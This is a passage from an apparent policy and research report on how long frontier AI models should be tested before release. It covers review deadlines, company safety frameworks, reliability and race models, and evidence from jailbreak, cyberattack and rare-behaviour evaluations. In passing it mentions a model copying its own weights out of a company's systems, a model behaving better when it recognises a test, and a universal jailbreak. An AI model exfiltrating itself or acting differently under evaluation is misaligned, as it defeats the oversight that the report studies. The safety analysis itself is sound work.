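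The start date of the review period would matter as much as its length. If the period starts when a developer hands over the model, a company that answers questions slowly can use up much of it. If it starts only when the agency has everything it asked for, the agency can delay the start by asking for more. The meaning of "substantially modified" could also be disputed, because developers make frequent, small improvements to released models. A definition that covers only large changes would exempt many of these updates from review, while one that covers small changes could put the same model under review several times a year.

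A 60-day review would last about as long as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could keep that pace only by submitting a checkpoint well before the model was finished.

### State laws and incident deadlines

State laws in California and New York set deadlines for reporting but no minimum time for testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

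Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, for comment on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, including those of California, New York and Illinois. In return, it would require audits of the largest developers twice a year and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases.

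When audits take place every six months regardless of product launches, companies don't have to postpone releases to make time for them. But a company could release two or three models between audits. These audits are much better suited to checking how a company operates, including whether its monitoring works and whether staff follow its safety policy, than to deciding whether an upcoming model is safe to release.

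The European code has the most detailed incident deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, even before its release. These reports can prompt a new assessment of a model in use but cannot lengthen its first evaluation.

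### How often company policies call for tests

Company policies have usually specified when to test in more detail than how long testing should take. Early policies tied evaluation to effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first policy, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

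Converting these multiples into months requires knowing how fast compute is growing. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, tests at every *k*-fold increase come 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months apart. With tenfold growth a year, a doubling takes about 3.6 months, a fourfold increase 7.2 months and a sixfold increase 9.3 months. The method's main attraction is that tests automatically come closer together when growth is faster. Its weakness is that a model can become more dangerous without much more training, for example when someone connects it to better tools. Testing at intervals set in months catches some of these changes, which is presumably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind used both methods.

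OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the doubling rule and tied assessment to planned releases and significant changes in capability. This suits the company's more frequent updates but leaves more to judgement, because someone has to decide that a change is significant before thorough testing begins. Some policies, including OpenAI's, let a company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

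The European code lets signatories decide how to set the points at which they run their lighter tests, but they have to name and justify those points. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing power used to run the model, or the tools it can access. Tool access is an especially useful criterion for internal deployment, where the risk can jump when staff connect an existing model to the company's network.

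None of these intervals guarantees a long test. A company could evaluate its model at every doubling and spend one afternoon on each evaluation. Frequent short tests work well for showing that a model is approaching a threshold, which gives evaluators time to prepare a longer study before the model reaches it.

### Who would do the reviewing

Government reviews also need people to carry them out, and the American testing centre is not securely established. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for about a week each, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Trahan and Obernolte draft would authorise the centre and up to $100 million a year in funding from fiscal 2027 to 2029,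 but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The June order gives the central role to the NSA. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of that group. The NSA presumably has more people cleared to handle secret information about attacks. Developers may also need cleared staff, and Levi and colleagues advise them to prepare for this. Clearances can take months, so a company that waits until its model is ready could spend much of the 30 days with no one allowed to discuss the findings.

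The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres take no money from the developers. Another assessor would add time, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government review. The research centres would largely resolve the clearance problem, but it is less clear that they have enough spare staff to meet a 30-day deadline.

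Reviews could pile up quickly. If five developers each submitted a covered model every ten weeks, the agency would receive one every two weeks on average. It would have about two reviews under way at any time if each took 30 days, and more than four if each took 60. Releases also tend to come in clusters, so the number would be higher in the busiest weeks. Under the American AI Security Act, some of the models in such a queue could reach the public because the time allowed for their review had run out.

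### British access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of American companies and probably also on that of the American government. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release, and that the administration had since reversed the decision. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the story relies on one newspaper's account.

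If the account is right, it may explain why the institute could test Claude Mythos 5 in June but had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Nobody has publicly confirmed the connection. The reversal lets developers share models again but does not require them to, and it does not guarantee the institute a minimum number of days for testing.

A gap in British testing would matter more because the American framework is narrow. The institute tests models' hacking ability and looks for ways around their safeguards, such as the universal jailbreak it found for GPT-5.5. The June order does not direct American agencies to look for such flaws. A developer's outside testers could also find them, but they work for the company whose release depends on the result.

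### Writing the rules early

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that companies and governments should issue rules on AI risk early and revise them as they learn. He proposes if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, or else delay.

The argument is strongest where waiting for better science would mean having no rule while capabilities grow. An imperfect number can also be useful. When the European code was published in July 2025, nobody had shown by experiment that 20 business days was the right length, but Charnock and colleagues could then measure companies' practice against it. Companies that disagree with the figure also now have a specific number to dispute.

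One objection to rules that are easy to revise is that they are also easy to loosen. A company may change a threshold because it has learned that the threshold was badly chosen, or because the threshold is inconvenient a week before a launch, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. In drafts of the American order, the limit fell from 90 days to 30 before any review had taken place under either version, so the change cannot have come from experience with reviews.

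Samwald and colleagues try to keep revisions to safety frameworks honest by making them visible. A signatory must keep its framework at least up to the state of the art, record how and why it changed each version, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change. It must also have approved a framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. These rules make it easier to spot a last-minute change made for convenience, but they do not clearly prevent one. A stricter rule would let companies tighten their requirements immediately but make any loosening apply only to the next model, so that no team could relax a standard to meet its own release date.

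## What theory says about when to stop testing

Testers tend to find the easy faults first, so they find fewer each week, while every week of delay costs money. Software engineers have long used this pattern to calculate the best day to release a program. The same calculation gives a rough first answer for AI models, but it leaves out harm that nobody can undo, what developers learn once people use a model, and pressure from rivals.

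### One developer

Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published the best-known model of software testing in 1979. A program starts with *a* faults, and testers find new ones at a rate proportional to the number that remain. If *m(t)* is the number they expect to have found by day *t*, then

*dm/dt = b(a − m)*

where *b* is the rate at which each remaining fault turns up. Testers start with nothing found, so the solution, as *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives it, is

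*m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))*

and *ae^(−bt)* faults remain.

The developer also needs three costs: *c1* for a fault fixed before release, *c2* for a fault fixed after release (including the harm it does in the meantime), and *c3* for each day of delay. If the developer releases on day *T*, the total cost is

*C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T*

On day *T* testers find *ab·e^(−bT)* faults a day, and each one saves *c2 − c1*. The developer should stop when the daily saving has fallen to the daily cost of delay, so that *ab·e^(−bT)(c2 − c1) = c3*. Solving for *T* gives the best release time:

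*T\* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]*

Suppose a model has 50 faults, *b* is 0.1 a day, and the costs are *c1* = 1, *c2* = 21 and *c3* = 10. Then *T\** is 10 × ln 10, or about 23 days, and five faults remain. By then testers find one fault every two days, which saves 10 a day, equal to the daily cost of delay (*c3*).

| Days of testing | Faults left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 25 | 617 |
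| 16 | 10 | 412 |
| 23 | 5 | 380 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 62 | 0.1 | 672 |

The total changes little near the best date. Releasing a week early or late adds less than 10%, but stopping after seven days of testing adds about 60%. In this example, avoiding a very short test is much more important than finding the exact optimum.

If each day of delay costs 20 instead of 10, the best release time drops to about 16 days and ten faults remain. In general, the number of faults left at the best release time is *c3/[b(c2 − c1)]*, which does not depend on how many there were at the start. At a delay cost of 10 a day, a developer whose model started with 100 faults should therefore test for a week longer and still release it with five. Under the same formula, it is best not to test at all if a day's delay costs 100 or more in this example. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software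 Testing* (2009) describes the other extreme, in which faults are so expensive after release that the best choice is not to use the system.

A developer that minimises cost knowingly releases a model with faults in it. A safety gate might require, say, a 95% chance that no fault appears in the first week of use. In the Goel-Okumoto model, that chance is *e^(−[m(T+7) − m(T)])* for a release on day *T*. It is only 8% after 23 days of testing and reaches 95% after about 62 days. So even if people who want to minimise total cost and people who want a gate agreed completely about the faults, much of their disagreement could remain.

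The best date to stop testing also depends on whose costs are counted. If each fault left in the model costs outsiders another 80 that the developer does not pay, the best date for society is about day 39, with one fault left, but the developer's best date is still day 23. Users also lose something during a delay, and adding their losses to the daily cost makes the best date for society earlier.

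Goel and Okumoto's calculation also leaves out the risk from testing itself. If each day of testing adds an expected harm of 10, the effect is the same as doubling *c3*, and the best day to stop is again day 16. A developer can usually do better by isolating the tests than by ending them early.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

A developer has to estimate *a* and *b* from the faults found so far, which is hard to do after a short test. If there are 50 faults and *b* is 0.1, testers should find about 20 in the first five days. They should also find about 20 if there are 100 faults and *b* is 0.044. About 30 faults would then remain in the first case and 80 in the second, and the best release dates are day 23 and day 49 respectively. After five days the developer can hardly tell which case applies, and so cannot reliably decide how long to test.

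*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the Goel-Okumoto assumptions, including a constant rate of discovery for each fault and repairs that are instant and perfect. Neither assumption fits AI models well. Some jailbreaks take minutes to find, whereas a backdoor may never turn up in ordinary testing. If 25 of the 50 faults have a *b* of 0.18 and the other 25 have a *b* of 0.02, testers still find five a day at the start. After 23 days about 16 faults remain instead of five, yet testers find slightly fewer new ones each day than the simple model predicts. Finding few faults in the final week can therefore mean that few are left or that the remaining ones are hard to find. If the hard ones also do the most damage, the average cost *c2* is too low for the faults that survive testing.

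Some faults also stay hidden until testers have dealt with others. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) gives a variant for this case:

*m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / [1 + ((1 − r)/r)e^(−bt)]*

Here *r* is the share of faults that testers can find at the outset. It is often low for AI evaluators, who have yet to work out how to elicit a model's full ability. If *r* is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, testers find only about eight faults in the first week. The rate of discovery peaks around day 14, and the best release date moves from day 23 to about day 37. An evaluator given a week with the model would have to stop while the rate of discovery was still rising.

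Faults in AI models aren't independent. A single way around a safeguard can expose dozens of harmful abilities, and all copies of a model share its weaknesses. One large shared fault makes the outcome less predictable than 50 small independent ones, even if the average harm is the same.

Perfect repair is probably the least realistic assumption. A programmer can often correct the line of code that caused a failure, but a developer who retrains a model may remove the bad behaviour only in the tested examples, or create a new problem. If only half of the repairs work, the number of faults falls half as fast. The best release date in the example then moves later, to about a month, and about ten faults remain at release instead of five. These figures also assume that testers notice when a repair has failed.

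The theoretical model fits safeguard testing best, since that work produces a series of failures that can be counted. It fits capability evaluation less well, because a finding that an AI model can help build a weapon isn't a fault that the developer removes immediately, and one such finding can change the whole release plan.

### What a clean test can rule out

Evaluators often want to know what they can conclude when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and that *n* test runs are independent and resemble real use. The chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

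*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a model would fail about a million times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. Evaluators would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to 1,000 failures in a billion uses. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about one in 630.

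Even a large test can miss rare failures. If some kind of misconduct never appeared in the roughly 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with GPT-6 Astra, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000 tasks of that kind. A company whose agents do a million such tasks a day could still see it more than 50 times daily. Evaluators have measured models' failure rates over many more attempts, and those measurements are a better basis for forecasts than a count of zero.

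A developer can run 3,000 short tests in parallel overnight, so a longer window helps little if evaluators spend it repeating the same test. It helps more if they write different tests. The bound that repeated runs place on the failure rate applies only to situations like the ones tested, so 3,000 runs of one office task do not bound the failure rate on another. The bound also fails if the model behaves better because it recognises a test, or if attackers search for the one request in a million that works.

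### Irreversible harm and learning from use

Faults that cause irreversible harm need different treatment from faults that a developer can patch the next day. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one criterion for tracking a risk closely is that the harm would be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. The framework also notes that a company can learn about existing risks from past deployments, but that new kinds of severe risk may need safeguards before anyone has been harmed.

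How much longer a developer should test for such risks depends heavily on how fast testing reduces them. Suppose the harm from each remaining fault grows a thousandfold, so that *c2 − c1* rises from 20 to 20,000. Because the Goel-Okumoto formula contains a logarithm, the best release date moves only from day 23 to day 92. If the remaining risk instead falls in proportion to 1/*t*, as the bound in the rule of three does when evaluators run the same number of trials each day, the cost has the form *A/t + c3·t*. This is lowest at *t* = √(*A/c3*), so a thousandfold increase in harm justifies about 32 times as much testing, which would extend 23 days to about two years. A commercial developer might accept 92 days but is unlikely to accept two years, and nobody knows which curve better describes the worst risks.

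Developers may also learn from a limited release about faults that testers would never have thought to look for. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden fault. A full release gains 100 if the model is sound and loses 2,000 if it isn't, for an expected loss of 110. The developer could instead try the model on 1% of users first. If gains and losses scale with the number of users, the trial has an expected loss of about 1. If the trial always exposes the fault, the developer can then release sound models and withdraw faulty ones, for an overall expected gain of about 89.

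This result holds only if the trial is reliable enough at exposing faults and the harm during it stays small. If the trial exposes a faulty model less than about 56% of the time, the developer would do better not to release the model at all. If one user in the trial could cause the whole loss of 2,000, for example by building a weapon, the expected loss is about 109 even when the trial always exposes the fault. If ordinary testing would find the same fault at a lower cost than the trial, the developer should use ordinary testing instead.

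Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem for a whole economy. In their model, businesses in many sectors can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may cause damage, and society learns about the risks over time. The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up later. This path can include limited use fairly early, which makes most sense when damage in the first sectors stays contained, early use reveals something about the risk, and society can still change course. The case for early use is weaker if society would learn just as much by waiting, perhaps because researchers were developing better tests.

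Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption if potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more productive technology then has greater benefits but can also do more damage, so information about its risks becomes more valuable. Under these assumptions, the finding goes against the common argument that rapid progress increases the loss from each week of delay.

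In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, businesses adopt a technology inefficiently if they do not pay for all the damage it causes. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the resulting proposal as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent would be to release the same AI model early for low-risk work and late, or never, for work in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The economic model covers adoption over years, so it can't determine whether a company should test for three weeks or six.

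### Rivals

Competition can raise the cost of delay. Suppose that two developers in the first example each plan to test for 23 days, and then one decides to release earlier. If this doubles the other's daily cost of delay, the other's best release date moves up to day 16. If both release on day 16, neither gains a lead, but each model is released with ten faults instead of five.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the standard model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main features. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. If the team wins, *s* is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is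 a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how much they mind losing to the winner.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team stays behind, it gets (1 − *h*)*s*. Staying behind is at least as good when *s* ≤ Δ/*h*, so the leader can choose safety up to Δ/*h* without being overtaken, or full safety if its lead is at least *h*. A leader that is only slightly ahead of a bitter rival (high *h*) has to give up almost all its safety.

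Adding teams usually narrows the capability gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly at random, that gap averages μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With μ = 1 and *h* = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving *h*, so that teams mind losing half as much, lowers the two-team figure to 42%. Adding rivals matters less when μ is large, because differences in ability then affect who wins more than corner-cutting does.

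Knowing more about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and each extra win is worth *hs* more than a loss. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut lowers its expected payoff by δ. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*nh*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and the same values as before, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when everyone knows who is ahead. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and release models every few weeks, so they know a fair amount about each other's public models.

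These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one prize, in which one team's disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that a setback falls on the team that took the risk. Safe teams pay an extra cost and develop at normal speed, while unsafe teams develop *v* times as fast but risk losing everything with probability *p*.

Suppose two teams are competing for a prize so close that the extra cost of safety hardly matters, and a safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one. Let *p* be the probability that an unsafe team loses its gains in a disaster, and *v* the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. Per unit of time, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But a team that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe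 development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, both teams would gain from a rule requiring safety, even though neither would choose safety alone. Above 78%, they don't need the rule. Below 33%, the rule would leave both teams worse off, although outsiders might still gain.

Developers have less incentive to race when they suffer for their own carelessness, for example by losing customers, facing lawsuits or having to stop training after an incident. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a catastrophe would hurt everyone, developers may race regardless of how large it would be. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, a developer faces the same risk whether or not it waits, so its decision depends only on the advantage of being first.

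That argument depends on the rival acting the same way whatever the developer does. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and that releasing a system causes an expected loss of 100 to everyone. The developer should then expect to do better by waiting if the chance that its rival will go ahead is below 90%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the standard case for racing on similar grounds, since racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It also objects that people may overestimate the prize and that racing increases several kinds of risk. The disagreement is largely about how much one developer's restraint changes what the others do, which is an empirical question that can't be settled with these models alone.

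### Company policies that depend on rivals

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of capability if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to the world and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

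The clause is more cautious than the behaviour in the race model, where teams cut safety because they *expect* a rival to win. OpenAI has to wait until the rival has acted, and it must stay more protective than that rival. But this sets no fixed minimum, because if the least careful company weakens its safeguards twice, OpenAI could lower its own twice and still meet the condition.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause also doesn't cover the length of testing, so OpenAI could shorten an evaluation under competitive pressure without having to announce an adjustment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, so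 the clause may have changed since.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME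 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement cited slow government action, security standards that no company could meet by itself, and tests that often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which was enough to rule out a confident claim of safety but not enough to prove serious danger. Longer laboratory studies ended only after stronger models were available. This last problem would remain even if Anthropic had no rivals, as long as it kept improving its own models.

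The new policy still promises delays under certain conditions for "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protection. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result but won't necessarily delay.

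These rules contain no promise to delay when rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader chooses high safety when its lead is large and gives it up as the lead shrinks. The resemblance supports the model as an account of how companies think about commitments, but it does not prove that competition has shortened any particular test. Anthropic also promised some checks on this reasoning. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the July 2026 version.

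Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. This matters for the theory because a promise to pause can influence rivals only if they expect the company to keep it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is some evidence that one company's restraint can spread, though adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

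The simplest race model also fails to predict Anthropic's later voluntary delay. In November 2026 the company announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that chief executive Dario Amodei called this substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay may still have served the company's interests, since better security also protects its models from theft by competitors.

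OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Its leaders now want common standards, while others call for a coordinated slowdown. Such standards would reassure rivals only if they could check each other's safeguards. In the race model, information about capabilities makes close competitors cut corners, but reliable information about safeguards could let a company delay without guessing whether its rivals were delaying too.

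## Experiments on what more testing time reveals

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave similar teams different numbers of days with the same frontier model. Researchers have instead studied the effects of things that a longer evaluation window makes easier, such as attempting a task more times, using more computing power on each attempt, or testing a later version of the model. In most of these studies, more effort uncovered more ability. But the extra effort was often computing power or staff, which a developer could also provide in a short window.

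### Larger computing budgets

Evaluators usually limit how long an AI agent can work on a task by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests in which the institute and Irregular, a security company, gave models ten to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

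The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase, about five points per doubling, could be enough to put a model above a danger threshold. Each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the one before, but the average run cost only about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

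McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same software. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers and had a token budget ten to a thousand times the benchmark's usual one. The team also reused data from the institute's hacking tests.

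The table shows some of UK AISI's results, mostly from *More compute, more capability*. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, and its figures come from Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon is for an 80% success rate, whereas METR used 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
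| Two software benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million to between 5 and 10 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| The Last Ones | 10 million to 100 million | Average steps completed rose from 9.8 to about 16 of 32 |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual budget | No gain |

Extra computing power seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The health benchmark offers little such feedback. On some benchmarks in McFadyen's experiment, models also did better when they knew whether an answer was correct. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, but someone planning a biological weapon mostly lacks that feedback, so the results for hacking may not carry over to biology.

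Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. When UK AISI measured progress in hacking over a year of releases, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. This matters because evaluators often justify a short testing period on the grounds that the new model is only a small advance.

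The computing power an agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a person. According to UK AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task, and billions on a one-week task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for danger thresholds.

Evaluators can run many tasks side by side, so a larger budget need not take many more days. But they can't always replace one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a computer system. In those tasks each step depends on the last, so the steps can't run side by side. A serious evaluation of long tasks therefore has a minimum length, which rises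 as models become able to do longer work.

Evaluators can also put effort into better prompts and tools, but an early study by METR suggests these can matter less than further training. In 2024, METR compared versions of GPT-4 on its tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's additional training had raised performance by about 26 percentage points. METR's own work on prompts and tools added about eight, a gain that was not statistically significant. The study is several model generations old and shows only what one team achieved with simple changes. Still, if the pattern holds, outside evaluators who test a model before its final training may miss more than they could recover with a few extra weeks of prompting.

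### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The institute used The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this first checkpoint completed the whole attack, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

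The institute then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of one model can meaningfully change an estimate of what frontier models can do, even without a new release.

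Ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had the same chance of completing The Last Ones, the newer one would still complete it at least three more times than the older one in about 18% of comparisons. Including other tests gives stronger evidence that the checkpoints differed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months.

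Anthropic's partners received the stronger April version. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of that argument to results from the early checkpoint, which was weaker, though the tests may have been sound.

Evaluators who start early can reduce this problem by building and debugging their tests on the first checkpoint and then repeating them on the final one. The second round is likely to be much quicker. It should still cover more than a few favourite tasks, because UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

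Neither result is a firm upper limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token cap. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than many real ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

More runs also help evaluators find rare behaviour, but the rule of three limits what they can rule out when a test finds none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test.

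The team measures how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, even if it does not cause one during testing, and calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. For example, a prompt might produce a harmful answer once in a million tries. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will tend to include some with even higher ones.

Let *p(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

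*−ln p(n) = K·n^(−k)*

where *K* and *k* are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a straight line. The team fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the small test and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst prompt would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries at 10,000 prompts and once in 60 at 100,000. A developer could forecast this from a test in which no prompt had produced a harmful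 answer.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, which rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

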